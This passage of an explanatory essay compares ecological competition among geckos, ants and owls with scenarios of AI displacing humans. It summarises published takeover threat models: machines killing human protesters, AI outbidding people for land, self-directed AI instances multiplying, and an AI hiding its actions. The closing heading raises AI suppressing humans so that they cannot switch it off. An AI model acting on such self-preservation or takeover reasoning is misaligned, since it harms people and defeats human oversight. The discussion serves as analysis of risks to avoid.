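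The even split does not mean the two kinds are equally common in nature, because ecologists tend to run experiments where they already suspect competition. They also prefer organisms they can cage, count and remove, such as barnacles, small plants, ants and mice. Organisms that stay in one place are easy to work with, and they are also the most likely to overgrow each other or occupy space first. Large, wide-ranging animals are much harder to study this way.

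A removal experiment also shows that two species compete, but not how. To identify the mechanism, a researcher needs other observations, and a fight is easier to see than a shortage of food. Maurer found abundant evidence of active interference among birds but warned that this may be because interference is relatively easy to observe. The season matters too, since the Red-headed Woodpeckers in Illinois clashed with other birds mostly in autumn, when they were setting up winter territories. Exploitation is harder to demonstrate because, as in the experiments that kept birds away from trees, a drop in food does not prove that a competitor went hungry.

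According to Davidson, no experiment had yet supported diffuse competition, the combined effect of many species on one, as of 1985. If ten species each take a little of the food that a harvester ant needs, removing one frees so little that the ant may not respond. Experiments that remove a single species could therefore miss much of the exploitative competition in a community with many species, while the effect of a single aggressive rival would be easier to detect.

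### Why a decline needs an experiment

Invasions let ecologists watch displacement over larger areas and longer periods than most experiments cover. But Juliano (1998) warns that when a native species declines as an invader spreads, competition is only one possible explanation. The invader could also carry a disease or support predators that eat more of the native species. People may also have cleared the native species' habitat at about the time the invader arrived.

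Juliano recommends combining records of a species' decline with field experiments that test the suspected mechanism. He describes this combination as uncommon but very productive, and his examples include research on crayfish and Pacific island geckos.

### House geckos on Pacific islands

Since the 1930s, people have accidentally carried the common house gecko, *Hemidactylus frenatus*, to many tropical Pacific islands where the mourning gecko, *Lepidodactylus lugubris*, was already common. *Invasions and Competitive Displacement among House Geckos in the Tropical Pacific* (Case, Bolger and Petren, 1994) reports counts of both species on buildings in towns and suburbs. Mourning geckos were almost nine times as numerous on islands without house geckos as on islands with them.

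Islands differ in many ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that the house gecko caused the difference. Case and Petren's team also compared surveys of buildings in Hawaii and Fiji from different years and found that the proportion of house geckos had risen significantly. That proportion could rise without any decline in the native species. If house geckos increased from 100 to 300 while mourning geckos stayed at 100, the mourning geckos' share would fall from a half to a quarter. Together with the ninefold difference between islands, however, the surveys make a real decline likely.

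Petren and Case (1996), in *An Experimental Demonstration of Exploitation Competition in an Ongoing Invasion*, attributed the displacement to the house gecko depleting the insects that both species eat. They note that displacement is rapid and is easier when insects are clumped. On buildings, insects clump around electric lights.

Interference could explain the effect of clumping just as well. A lamp that attracts insects every night provides abundant, concentrated and predictable food, and Maurer expects animals to fight over food like this. A gecko could guard the lamp and keep its rival away from uneaten insects. It could also catch insects so quickly that few remained for the other species. Native geckos would decline faster around lights in either case, so researchers also need to know how many insects are left and whether hungry geckos can reach them.

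Anole Annals' *It's Not What You Eat, It's Where You Deplete* (2026) describes a recent experiment on introduced lizards in Hawaii. The researcher had previously measured how much the lizards overlapped in diet, perch height and body temperature, but changed the design because of Tilman's R* theory and measured prey populations, lizard demographics and feeding rates in the new experiment. Overlap in diet is weak evidence of exploitative competition because two species can eat the same insects and both still have enough food.

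R* also helps to explain the disadvantage the house gecko had to overcome. Mourning geckos reproduce without males, so the population spends no food on animals that lay no eggs. In the tank model, this would raise e, the number of offspring per unit of food, and lower R*. If males ate half the food in a sexual species that was otherwise identical, its R* would be twice as high. To match the mourning gecko, the sexual species would have to find food twice as well or die half as fast. The house gecko's advantage must have been large enough to make up for whatever it lost by raising males.

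That advantage depends on the habitat. In other large-scale experiments on the same invasion, researchers changed the physical structure of the geckos' surroundings. The changes had different effects on how well each species caught food, which altered how strongly they competed by exploitation. In the tank, species 1 has an R* of 1 and species 2 an R* of 2. An obstacle that halved the rate at which species 1 found food would raise its R* to 2 and remove its advantage. R* therefore describes a species in a particular place, and a value measured on a bare wall may not apply in a forest.

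Changing the habitat also unexpectedly altered territorial behaviour within one of the gecko species. In the tank, fighting among members of species 1 can raise the amount of food they leave from 1 to 2.5, enough for species 2 to live on. A change in how members of one species treat each other can therefore affect how much food is left for another, even if the two species never fight.

### Argentine ants in California

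Among native ants, species that find food quickly are often poor at defending it, although Adler, LeBrun and Feener found this trade-off consistently for only one type of bait. The Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, a South American species, seems to be an exception. Human and Gordon (1996), in *Exploitation and interference competition between the invasive Argentine ant, Linepithema humile, and native ant species*, studied both kinds of competition, as Holway did in 1999. *An Experimental Study of Competition Between Fire Ants and Argentine Ants* cites their work as evidence that introduced Argentine ants are better than native ants both at finding food and at taking it from competitors.

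An invader with enough workers can do both, even if the individual workers are not exceptional. Suppose three colonies, with the invented numbers in the table, search for the same bait. Each colony's chance of finding the bait in a given minute is roughly its number of workers multiplied by the chance for one worker, and its total fighting strength is the sum of its workers' strengths.

| Colony | Workers nearby | Chance that one worker finds the bait in a minute | Average time to find it | Strength per worker | Total strength |
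|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native finder | 20 | 1% | 5 minutes | 1 | 20 |
| Native fighter | 20 | 0.5% | 10 minutes | 2 | 40 |
| Invader | 100 | 0.5% | 2 minutes | 1 | 100 |

Suppose an invader's workers search no better than those of a native species that specializes in fighting, and fight no better than those of a native species that specializes in searching. With five times as many workers, the invader's colony still arrives first and wins the fight. A researcher could test whether numbers explain a real invader's success by comparing equal numbers of workers from each species. If the invader's advantage disappears, the trade-off between searching and fighting still applies to its individual workers, and the colony avoids it only by having more of them.

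Argentine ants can reach such numbers partly because workers from different nests often tolerate each other and form a unicolony. In many other ants, neighbouring colonies of the same species fight. In the tank, species 1 was three times as numerous without infighting as with it, so tolerance within a species can increase the number of possible attackers and leave less food for rivals.

Experiments in Doñana National Park in Spain, where the Argentine ant is also displacing native ants, suggest that several of its traits contribute to the displacement. The Argentine ant recruits large numbers of workers to food, forages both on the ground and in trees, and stays active over a wide range of temperatures. Each of these traits occurs in other ants, but the Argentine ant combines them with very large numbers. Its presence harmed some native species more than others.

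Argentine ants do not always displace neighbouring ant species. In South America, they live among many other ant species and often coexist with the red fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, another successful invader elsewhere. *An Experimental Study of Competition Between Fire Ants and Argentine Ants* discusses the idea that intense competition in their native range helped both species succeed elsewhere. In the south-eastern United States, where both are introduced, the Argentine ant now has a patchy and largely urban distribution, as would be expected if the fire ant had displaced it from much of the region.

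Madrzyk, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Mutual avoidance at resources by the native winter ant* that the winter ant, *Prenolepis imparis*, a native species in northern California, has also resisted the Argentine ant and sometimes displaced it. They recorded which ants were present at food baits over 120 minutes in natural habitats and in habitats that people had altered. The natural habitats had no Argentine ants, and all but two of the native species there stayed at a bait at least half the time after reaching it. This baseline is useful because a native ant that leaves a bait when Argentine ants are around might have left anyway. Researchers cannot measure interference through mutual avoidance by counting fights, since an ant that keeps away from a rival loses food without fighting.

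Bait experiments distinguish arriving first from holding on to food, so they can show both pre-emption and interference at a single bait. They provide less evidence about whether a colony survives. Bait is concentrated food, which favours ants that recruit quickly and defend what they find, while scattered food may favour ants that search alone. A colony that loses one bait in ten may also make up the loss elsewhere. To link lost baits to displacement, researchers also have to follow colonies as the invasion advances.

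The advance of Argentine ants may involve interference from the beginning. In the models, a few attackers do too little harm to help their species invade, but an ant colony arrives as a group. Argentine ants can spread over short distances when queens and workers walk to a new nest site, so at the edge of the invasion they can outnumber the nearest native colony even while they are rare in the wider landscape.

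### Barred owls and northern spotted owls

The northern spotted owl lives in old conifer forests along the Pacific coast, from British Columbia to northern California. The barred owl, a close relative, entered this range during the twentieth century. Observers confirmed barred owls in Washington in 1965, in Oregon in 1974 and in California in 1981.

Spotted owl losses follow the same order. According to *Modeling species co‐occurrence effects to inform invasive barred owl management*, long-term study sites have lost more than 80% of their spotted owls in Washington, more than 60% in Oregon and more than 50% in California. This pattern is consistent with barred owls having a greater effect over time, but logging had already harmed the species. Habitat loss was the main reason the US government listed it as threatened in 1990.

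Surveyors in the Oregon Coast Range monitored up to 204 sites for barred owls and spotted owls. Between 1990 and 2015, the number of sites with barred owls rose from 3 to 124. The number with spotted owls rose from 110 to a peak of 145, then fell to 48.

Some of the evidence for interference comes from researchers who have seen barred owls and spotted owls behave aggressively towards each other. Such encounters could injure or kill spotted owls. Barred owls are also heavier than spotted owls, by 5% among males and 22% among females.

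Spotted owls call less, and respond less to calls, when barred owls are present. An owl that stays silent may struggle to defend its territory or attract a mate, so barred owls could reduce spotted owl breeding without attacking. Researchers largely attribute the reduced calling to interference.

The spotted owls' silence also affects the record, because surveyors relied on getting them to respond. Owls that stopped answering could go undetected, so some of the apparent decline from 110 sites to 48 may reflect owls that were still present. The surveys probably missed some barred owls too, because the methods were not designed to detect that species.

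The evidence for exploitative competition is less direct. Spotted owls mainly hunt small mammals, including the dusky-footed woodrat and the northern flying squirrel, while barred owls eat a broader range of prey. A barred owl's home range is a third to a quarter the size of a spotted owl's, and one spotted owl site may contain two to four barred owl territories. Many more owls can therefore hunt on the same ground, and they could deplete the shared prey. To show that they do, researchers would need to compare prey numbers with and without barred owls and show that the difference reduces the survival or breeding of spotted owls.

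Where barred owls are common, spotted owls use different habitats and may settle in poorer ones. This shift could result from interference or exploitative competition, because an owl might leave good forest to escape aggression or to look for food that barred owls had not already taken.

Hybridisation between the two species, one alternative to competition, seems to explain little of the decline. Researchers found only 47 hybrids among more than 9,000 owls that they had banded.

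### Removing the barred owls

The strongest evidence that barred owls cause spotted owls' decline comes from two removal experiments, one by Diller and colleagues and one by Wiens and colleagues (2021). In both, spotted owls did better where researchers removed barred owls than where they left them. Signs of recovery included higher site occupancy, better survival and more new birds joining the population. The California spotted owl, a closely related subspecies, returned to areas it had lost in the northern part of its range after people culled the barred owls there.

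Logging, weather and fires can affect spotted owls both where barred owls were removed and where they remained. If spotted owls recover only in the removal areas, the recovery is hard to explain without the loss of barred owls. But removal stopped both the barred owls' aggression and their hunting, so the experiments showed that barred owls were causing the harm without showing how much came from interference and how much from exploitative competition.

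Experimenters can distinguish interference from exploitation by removing one species and measuring how quickly the other responds. Suppose 90 individuals of species 1 are driving a few of species 2 out of a tank. They eat the shared resource, and each also lowers species 2's growth rate by 0.01 through attacks. Species 2 declines at a rate of 1.0 per unit of time. If an experimenter removes all of species 1, the attacks stop at once and the rate of decline drops to 0.1. Species 2 starts to grow only after the resource has risen from 1 to 2. An immediate improvement points to interference, and a further improvement as the resource recovers points to exploitation.

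Researchers used this difference in timing to study communities of insect-eating mammals. They removed some individuals of the dominant species every hour for 24 hours, and the number of subordinate animals they caught rose hour by hour. The animals' invertebrate prey increased slowly or inconsistently over the next three months, so extra food could not explain the response. Related species also avoided traps that carried each other's scent.

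The experiment is good evidence that the dominant animals kept subordinates away from feeding sites. It does not show how much this reduced the subordinate populations, because the animals that appeared within hours had moved there rather than been born there. Populations take longer to respond, whether the competition is by interference or exploitation.

Interference and exploitative competition are especially hard to separate in barred owl removal experiments. If a spotted owl starts calling again within days of a removal, prey recovery is unlikely to be the reason. Higher survival and recruitment take years to measure, and by then woodrats and flying squirrels may also have increased. Recording calls frequently and counting prey repeatedly after a removal could help separate the two effects.

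### A model of the owls' decline

*Modeling species co‐occurrence effects to inform invasive barred owl management* fitted competition equations to the Oregon record. The best-fitting version was:

dx/dt = a₁x[1/(1 + ky) − x] − b₁xy

dy/dt = a₂y(1 − y) − b₂xy

Here x is the proportion of sites with spotted owls and y is the proportion with barred owls. The growth rates are a₁ for spotted owls and a₂ for barred owls, and b₁ and b₂ measure the competition each faces from the other. With the extra term, k, barred owls lower the spotted owl's growth rate further. When k is 0, the equations are the Lotka–Volterra equations in a slightly different form.

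The researchers compared this one-way version with the ordinary Lotka–Volterra equations and with a version in which the extra effect ran both ways. The relative support for the three models, scaled to add up to 1, was 0.80 for the one-way version, 0.20 for the two-way version and 0.003 for the ordinary equations. Only the extra effect is one-way, since spotted owls can still slow the growth of barred owls through the term with b₂.

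The estimates were 0.064 for a₁, 0.085 for b₁, 0.547 for a₂, 0.307 for b₂ and 4.725 for k. They are enough to apply the test of invasion from rarity. If spotted owls occupied every site, a few barred owls would increase at 0.547 − 0.307 = 0.24 per year. If barred owls occupied every site, spotted owls would change at

0.064/(1 + 4.725) − 0.085 ≈ −0.074 per year

and halve about every 9 years. Barred owls therefore exclude spotted owls whatever the starting numbers. The model predicts that spotted owls could disappear from the study area by 2065.

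The researchers state that k covers all the effects of living together, including exploitation, so the better fit with k is not by itself evidence of interference, even though earlier work used the same term to represent fear of a competitor. The form of the term does not separate the two either, because it also arises in the tank model, where species affect each other only by consuming the same nutrient. When the nutrient adjusts quickly in that model, consumers reduce it in proportion to 1/(1 + kN), where k is their feeding rate divided by the flow rate.

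The first barred owls do more harm than later ones, and k captures this difference. In the fitted model, an increase in barred owls from no sites to 10% of sites lowers the growth rate of a small spotted owl population by about 0.029 per year, while an increase from 90% to 100% lowers it by only about 0.010. This could be because one pair of barred owls is enough to silence the spotted owls at a site, or because the first arrivals take the prey that is easiest to catch.

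Without the extra effect (k = 0) and with the other estimates unchanged, barred owls would still exclude spotted owls, but more slowly. Spotted owls surrounded by barred owls would decline at a rate of 0.021 per year, halving about every 33 years.

The reported interval for k, from 4.69 to 4.77, probably makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The researchers explored possible values with 5,000 random steps of about 0.001 each, which would typically move a value only about 0.07 from its starting point. The intervals for all five parameters are between 0.07 and 0.15 wide, although k is more than 70 times as large as a₁. The widths may reflect how far the search moved as much as the range of values consistent with the owl data. The researchers warn that their central conclusions do not hold for every plausible set of values.

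### How large a cull would have to be

The model also gives an estimate of how many barred owls managers would need to remove. Let c be the proportion of occupied barred owl sites that they clear each year. While spotted owls are rare, barred owls then settle at

y = 1 − c/a₂

Spotted owls can increase only if 0.064/(1 + 4.725y) is greater than 0.085y, which requires y, the share of sites held by barred owls, to be less than about 31%. The cull must therefore clear at least 0.547 × 0.69, or about 38%, of occupied sites a year, which agrees with the figure of about 40% from the researchers' simulations.

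At a culling rate of 30%, barred owls would still occupy about 45% of sites, and spotted owls would disappear locally by 2090 in the simulations. At rates above 50%, spotted owls outnumber barred owls within 14 years of the start of the cull. An earlier analysis of the same record using the ordinary Lotka–Volterra equations gave a necessary rate of 47%, so the case for a large cull does not depend on the extra term in the newer model.

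The researchers assume that clearing one site means removing six barred owls, based on two to four pairs per site. Clearing 40% of the 124 sites occupied in 2015 would therefore mean removing about 300 owls from about 50 sites in the first year.

The required rate may be too high. If surveyors missed more barred owls than spotted owls, the model attributed the decline to too few barred owls and so overestimated the effect of each. If spotted owls stopped calling, the model also overestimated their decline.

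Other simplifications in the model may make recovery look easier than it is. The model treats the area as isolated, but young barred owls can travel more than 100 km, so newcomers may replace those that managers remove. Because barred owls can live at high densities, removing 40% of the birds may not clear 40% of the sites. The US Fish and Wildlife Service's strategy recommends continuing removals at a site for at least five years.

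Leaving some forest to the spotted owl is unlikely to be enough to stop its decline. In the flycatcher simulation, the weaker species could survive in poorer territories that the dominant species did not use. But barred owls use many kinds of mature forest, and few if any spotted owl territories seem unsuitable for them. A large analysis found that some habitat features reduced the barred owl's effect on spotted owls but did not reverse the decline.

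### When numbers increase both kinds of harm

A broad diet like the barred owl's can increase the harm a species does through both exploitation and interference. Suppose species 2 in the tank also eats something that species 1 cannot use, and this food adds 0.15 to its birth rate. Its R* for the shared resource falls from 2 to 0.5, below species 1's R* of 1. Species 2 now displaces species 1 by exploitation alone, even though it is no better at finding the shared food. If it is also aggressive, the extra food supports more attackers. Barred owls could similarly keep woodrats scarce while living partly on other prey, and that other prey would also support more barred owls to drive spotted owls away.

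Interference can in turn increase the winner's numbers. An ant colony that takes a bait from its rivals can raise more workers, which then find the next bait sooner and defend it better.

This feedback makes it hard to say how much of a displacement each mechanism caused. In the earlier example, 90 individuals of species 1 make species 2 decline at 1.0 per unit of time through their eating and attacks. Without the attacks, the rate would be 0.1, so interference seems to account for 90% of the decline. But if scarce food had kept species 1 at 9 individuals, each as aggressive as before, more of the shared resource would be left and species 2 would grow at about 0.24. Species 1 reached 90 by exploiting the resource, so by this second comparison exploitation accounts for the whole decline.

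## Scenarios and models of AI displacing humans through resource use

Several economists and AI researchers have described futures in which AI systems displace humans largely through exploitative competition, by taking over the land, energy and income that people need.

Land and energy are the easiest resources to compare with the nutrient in the tank, because both people and machines use them. Machines do not eat, but they could use the land, water and energy needed to grow food. Most people buy their food, so they can go hungry even when shops are full if others have bid up the price. In a market economy, the closest equivalent of the resource level R is therefore how much a person's income will buy, which machines can reduce by pushing prices up or wages down.

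R* is the resource level at which a population's births just balance its deaths. The human equivalent is roughly a subsistence income, the least a person can live on. A machine's equivalent is the income that just covers its electricity, repairs and eventual replacement. If machines can do the same work as people for less, they have the lower R*.

Human births follow income less closely than births in the tank follow food. Deaths already outnumber births in many rich countries. If machines made housing and education expensive enough, people might have so few children that the population shrank long before anyone went hungry.

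### Where the comparison fails

Bacteria take whatever food reaches them, but most farmland, mines and power stations belong to someone. A firm that wants a field for its machines has to buy or rent it, and the owner gains. Trade can also increase what people have. Machines on one field might make fertiliser that raises the harvest on ten others, whereas each new individual of species 1 in the tank can only lower R.

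People can also see a shortage coming and pass laws to prevent it. Most importantly, they build and run the AI systems they would be competing with. These systems depend on human workers for chips, power lines and repairs, whereas neither species in the tank needs the other to reproduce. People could therefore, in principle, stop making more AI systems.

Ownership also makes it harder to separate exploitation from interference, because ownership depends on enforcement. If a company puts solar panels on farmland, people lose the harvest through exploitative competition. If guards then keep hungry people off the remaining farms, they are defending a territory, which is interference. Even when no guard acts, people who cannot afford food may stay off a farm because they expect someone to stop them.

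### Starvation without intent to kill

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. It sorts these futures by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. It presents them as possibilities to avoid, not as forecasts.

In their scenario without such an intent, language models take over business correspondence and humanoid robots become common in homes and on streets. Many people come to see their robots as friends, and some countries grant them legal rights. From 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon become the main producers and consumers. Humans become a minority of voters, and only a tiny fraction of people still matter to the economy, as owners of robots.

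Solar panels and other machine infrastructure then become more profitable than farming in more and more regions. Food supplies shrink, and pollution in some regions rises to levels that poison people but do not affect machines. Within a few years after farming is abandoned worldwide, most of the remaining humans die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

The loss of farmland is exploitative competition, since restoring the farms would end the hunger. Pollution harms people no matter how much food they have, just as colicin harms sensitive bacteria, so in ecology it would count as interference, which does not require intent. It is not direct suppression, however, because nobody is harming people on purpose.

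Direct suppression begins when some humans use violence to try to regain political control, and the machines quickly kill them off "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman count a catastrophe as intentional if someone meant to kill only some people but almost everyone died as a result. They still class this scenario as unintentional, presumably because most people starve.

That classification is reasonable only if the protests would have failed anyway. If the protesters could have won back enough farmland to feed everyone, killing them made the mass starvation possible, even if the killings themselves accounted for few of the deaths. Robots greatly outnumber people by this stage, so the protests may have had little chance of succeeding. But the robots reached those numbers by taking over work and resources, so exploitation would also have helped them win the fighting.

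The scenario is faster than competitive exclusion in the tank, where the loser dies out by leaving too few offspring. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through falling births. If people stopped having children, the last of them could live about another century. Starvation can kill adults within weeks or months, but it also gives them a strong reason to fight.

### How machines could outbid people

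In a market, land can go to machines while people are hungry if the machines' owners can pay more for it. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) explains how people might lose the ability to compete. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task.

In a competitive market, a worker's wage roughly equals the extra output that one more worker would produce. If the number of workers grows while the amount of land stays fixed, each worker has less land and adds less output, so wages fall. Without AGI, starvation eventually limits this fall by shrinking the workforce until wages return to subsistence. With AGI, firms can keep adding machines as long as each earns more than it costs to run. Korinek (2021) likewise argues that wages would then depend on the cost of using a machine, which could be less than a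 human needs to live.

Korinek had already presented a formal model in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), where AIAs are artificially intelligent agents. The simplest version is:

Y = T^α × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1 − α)

Y is total output, and T is the fixed supply of an input such as land. Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivities, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output depends on T. Each human needs sₕ units of output to survive and reproduce, and each machine needs sₘ.

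If both populations live only on wages, humans break even when the wage for one unit of work is sₕ/Aₕ, and machines break even at sₘ/Aₘ. The wage therefore corresponds to R, and the two break-even wages correspond to the populations' R* values. The population with the lower break-even wage keeps growing until the wage is too low to sustain the other.

As an invented example, suppose α is one half and there are 100 units of land and 25 people. People and machines are equally productive, but a person needs 1 unit of output and a machine needs only 0.25. Without machines, output is 50. Half of it goes to wages, so each person earns exactly 1. Firms then add machines until there are 375, which raises output to 200 and lowers the wage to 0.25. Doubling the land would not help workers for long, because firms would add machines until the wage returned to 0.25.

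The other half of output goes to landowners, and this income rises from 25 to 100. Suppose five of the 25 people own all the land in equal shares.

| Situation | Wage per person | Total income of each landowner | Total income of each other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before machines | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| With machines | 0.25 | 20.25 | 0.25 |
| With machines and a 15% tax on land income, paid to the others | 0.25 | 17.25 | 1 |

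Without the tax, 20 people cannot afford to live, although the economy produces four times as much as before. If all 25 had equal shares of the land, each would have an income of 4.25, compared with 2 before the machines arrived. Income from property, which has no equivalent in the tank, can reverse the outcome.

### Wages, property and redistribution

Korinek and Stiglitz argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that governments could under plausible conditions compensate the losers through taxes that do not discourage production, such as a land tax, since taxing land does not reduce the amount of it. In the illustration, a 15% tax restores the other 20 people to their original income. If the cost of running a machine fell to 0.1, wages would fall too, but land income would rise to 250 and a tax of about 7% would be enough.

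The illustration makes compensation look easier than it might be, because it treats all output as one product that people can live on. Growing food specifically requires land, and Barnett imagines a large population of AGIs pushing up the price of land until a person's wages no longer buy enough to eat. Payments to people would then have to keep up with the price of food.

Korinek and Stiglitz discuss how to save humanity from the "Malthusian destiny" that very advanced AI might bring. The danger is that machines become cheaper to make and run while human needs stay much the same. At first, people may gain from the extra production, because machines mostly compete for materials such as silicon that people have little use for. Later, the competition extends to land and energy. Landowners could still support themselves, but they might be tempted to sell, since machines could outbid other people.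 One possible safeguard is a kind of human reservation of land and energy rights that people may use but not sell.

Barnett does not expect wages to fall immediately, because AGI could speed up innovation, which might make workers more productive and raise wages for many years. He doubts that productivity can grow forever, since even 1% growth a year would multiply it by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years, but these are his guesses, not results of the model.

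A common objection appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in what they are relatively good at and trading for the rest, even if machines are better at everything. Barnett accepts that people could still find work, but says this does not guarantee a wage high enough to buy food. He predicts low wages but not starvation, because people could live on dividends, government support or charity.

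### When governments and firms no longer need people

People who live on support instead of wages depend on others continuing to provide it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve human interests largely because they need human participation. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, work and serve as soldiers, which has encouraged them to provide schools and extend the right to vote.

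If AI systems took over this work, a strike would have little effect, and a government that taxed AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that profited from replacing workers could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the illustration, a 15% tax would keep the 20 people without land alive, but they could have no labour to withhold if the landowners refused to pay it.

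Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer through investments or government payments while losing control over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems may outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets may stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on. Only absolute disempowerment resembles competitive exclusion, but relative disempowerment could leave people unable to prevent it.

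Owning capital might not protect people from this loss of influence. Owners can tell a company what to do, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies which insist on close human oversight could lose to competitors that let AI systems make faster decisions. Owners might keep receiving dividends while understanding less and less of what their companies do. Kulveit and colleagues also illustrate a trajectory in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. In that case, workers might see little reason to object while they still had the power to do so.

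### Political resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat society as too passive. They include feedback that makes the loss of control worse but omit feedback that would slow it, such as public opposition. In earlier examples of such opposition, English textile workers destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička notes that AI now threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than those workers were.

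He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union's labour and welfare protections might soften job losses, and the Chinese government might limit how organisations use AI. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this, since they expect those who resist replacing people to lose out eventually to those who do not resist. A country that protected its workers could therefore become poorer or weaker than its rivals, but might still be able to feed its population.

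The historical cases do not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and he expects that many people whose jobs depend on AI would defend it. He mainly concludes that major social conflict is more likely than the gradual scenarios suggest. If opponents won, they could stop the displacement. If they were defeated by force, direct suppression would have helped to cause the displacement. Organised resistance therefore makes a long displacement by resource use alone less likely.

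### Lo and Zhao's model of two populations

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model how humans and AI systems affect each other's growth. Each AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power. An aligned instance spends some of its resources on a service to humans, while a self-directed one spends everything on making more instances. Human population growth per generation is:

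growth = γ + Λ(ν) × [fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

γ is the human growth rate without AI, and f is the share of AI activity that is aligned. β₊ measures the benefit of aligned activity, and β₋ the harm of self-directed activity. ν is the number of AI instances per human, and Λ(ν) is the strength of AI's influence, which grows with ν.

In an invented example, γ is 0.1, β₊ is 0.2, β₋ is 0.4 and Λ can approach but not exceed 1. If 20% of AI activity is aligned, the human population still grows at a rate of 0.016 per generation when Λ is 0.3, but it declines at a rate of nearly 0.18 as Λ approaches 1. AI systems can therefore become a threat by growing more numerous, even if they behave no worse. In this example, at least half of their activity must be aligned for the human population to grow at every level of AI influence.

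AI systems in the model do not have to care about people to behave in an aligned way. Instances that share the same software and equipment can all fail at once, and people may prefer to restore those that have helped them. Aligned behaviour then works like insurance. If people identify it perfectly and give no other reward, natural selection favours this aligned share:

f* = p/c − (1 − p) × h_A/h_H

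Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, and c is the fraction of an instance's resources that aligned behaviour uses. h_A measures how well AI systems can restore themselves, and h_H measures how much restoration people provide to each instance they help. If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, f* is 0 or 1 respectively.

With a 2% chance of failure and a c of 10%, selection favours an aligned share of at most 20%. The share falls to zero once the AI systems' own capacity for restoration (h_A) reaches about a fifth of the human contribution (h_H). If people have only a fixed total amount of help to give, doubling the number of AI instances halves h_H. If h_A starts at one-tenth of h_H, this doubling reduces the aligned share from about 10% to less than 1%.

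If AI systems can keep growing without human help, the dilution continues until selection no longer favours any aligned behaviour. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population then declines towards zero if AI can outgrow humans unaided and a fully self-directed AI population would eventually make human growth negative.

The outcome differs if AI systems cannot restore themselves. When the human population falls, people do less to restore AI systems, and each shared failure does more damage to the AI population. Its influence then weakens, which lets humans recover. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, the AI population can greatly reduce human numbers but cannot drive humans to extinction. In one simulation, the human population declined as the AI population grew, then recovered after the AI population collapsed. The AI population later grew again.

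Chance can also matter when AI systems can restore themselves. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions but different sequences of failures. In 52% of them, aligned behaviour became common enough within ten human generations to secure lasting human growth. Early failures could help by slowing AI growth while the human population, and with it the capacity for restoration, was still increasing.

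The harm term β₋, like the Lotka–Volterra competition coefficient, can represent hunger, pollution, killing or any mixture of them, so it does not separate resource drawdown from direct harm. Lo and Zhao state that they do not derive it from a model of production, consumption or resource allocation. Exploitative competition is a natural interpretation because self-directed instances use all their resources to multiply, but the equations contain no shared resource that runs down. If both populations doubled, the harm to each human would stay the same in the model, whereas on a fixed area of farmland everyone would have less. The model is therefore more useful for studying dependence than for predicting which kind of harm would displace people.

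### Energy beyond Earth and the last human refuges

Machines might not need to compete for farmland if they could get enough energy elsewhere. People use far less than 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth, and much more is available in space. If machines could operate more cheaply in space than on Earth, they might leave the planet's land to humans.

An extra energy source could also make machines more harmful to people, just as a second food made one competitor in the tank more harmful to the other. Energy from space could support more machines on Earth, including some that would be unprofitable on local power. It would protect people only if cost or law kept the machines off land that people needed.

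Even if machines took most of Earth's land, some people might survive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, describes his team's study of how AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. The team concluded that humans are so numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed that killing all of them would be very hard, though not impossible. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move to places that remained habitable, including the poles.

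Vermeer estimates that a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, so 10,000 people could live on roughly 20 square kilometres of average cropland. To cause extinction by drawdown alone, machines would have to make every such refuge unusable or too expensive. If people refused to leave the last farms, removing them would require force, which would be interference.

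Vermeer's team found one way to make the whole planet uninhabitable, which is to release a few hundred megatons of certain powerful greenhouse gases. That is less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year. Vermeer writes that none of the team's extinction scenarios "could happen by accident". An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and hide its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed.

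This argument is weaker against Critch and Tsimerman's scenario than against a secret plot. Vermeer assumes that an AI would have to evade international monitoring to produce the gases. If machines held most political power and pollution did not affect them, there might be nobody to evade. Producing such quantities as a by-product still seems unlikely. However, the three threats the team studied did not include an economy that gradually converted farmland to other uses. Their study makes extinction by resource use harder to believe, but it gives much less reason to doubt that most people could be displaced from most of the places where they now live.

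## Arguments that AI would suppress humans directly, and replies

Michael Vermeer's team thought that an AI could cause human extinction only if it set out to. An AI could have reasons to do so without hating people, since they might switch it off, build another AI that could challenge it, or hold resources that it wants soon. Killing, disabling or shutting out people for any of these reasons would be direct suppression, the counterpart of interference competition.

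### The off switch

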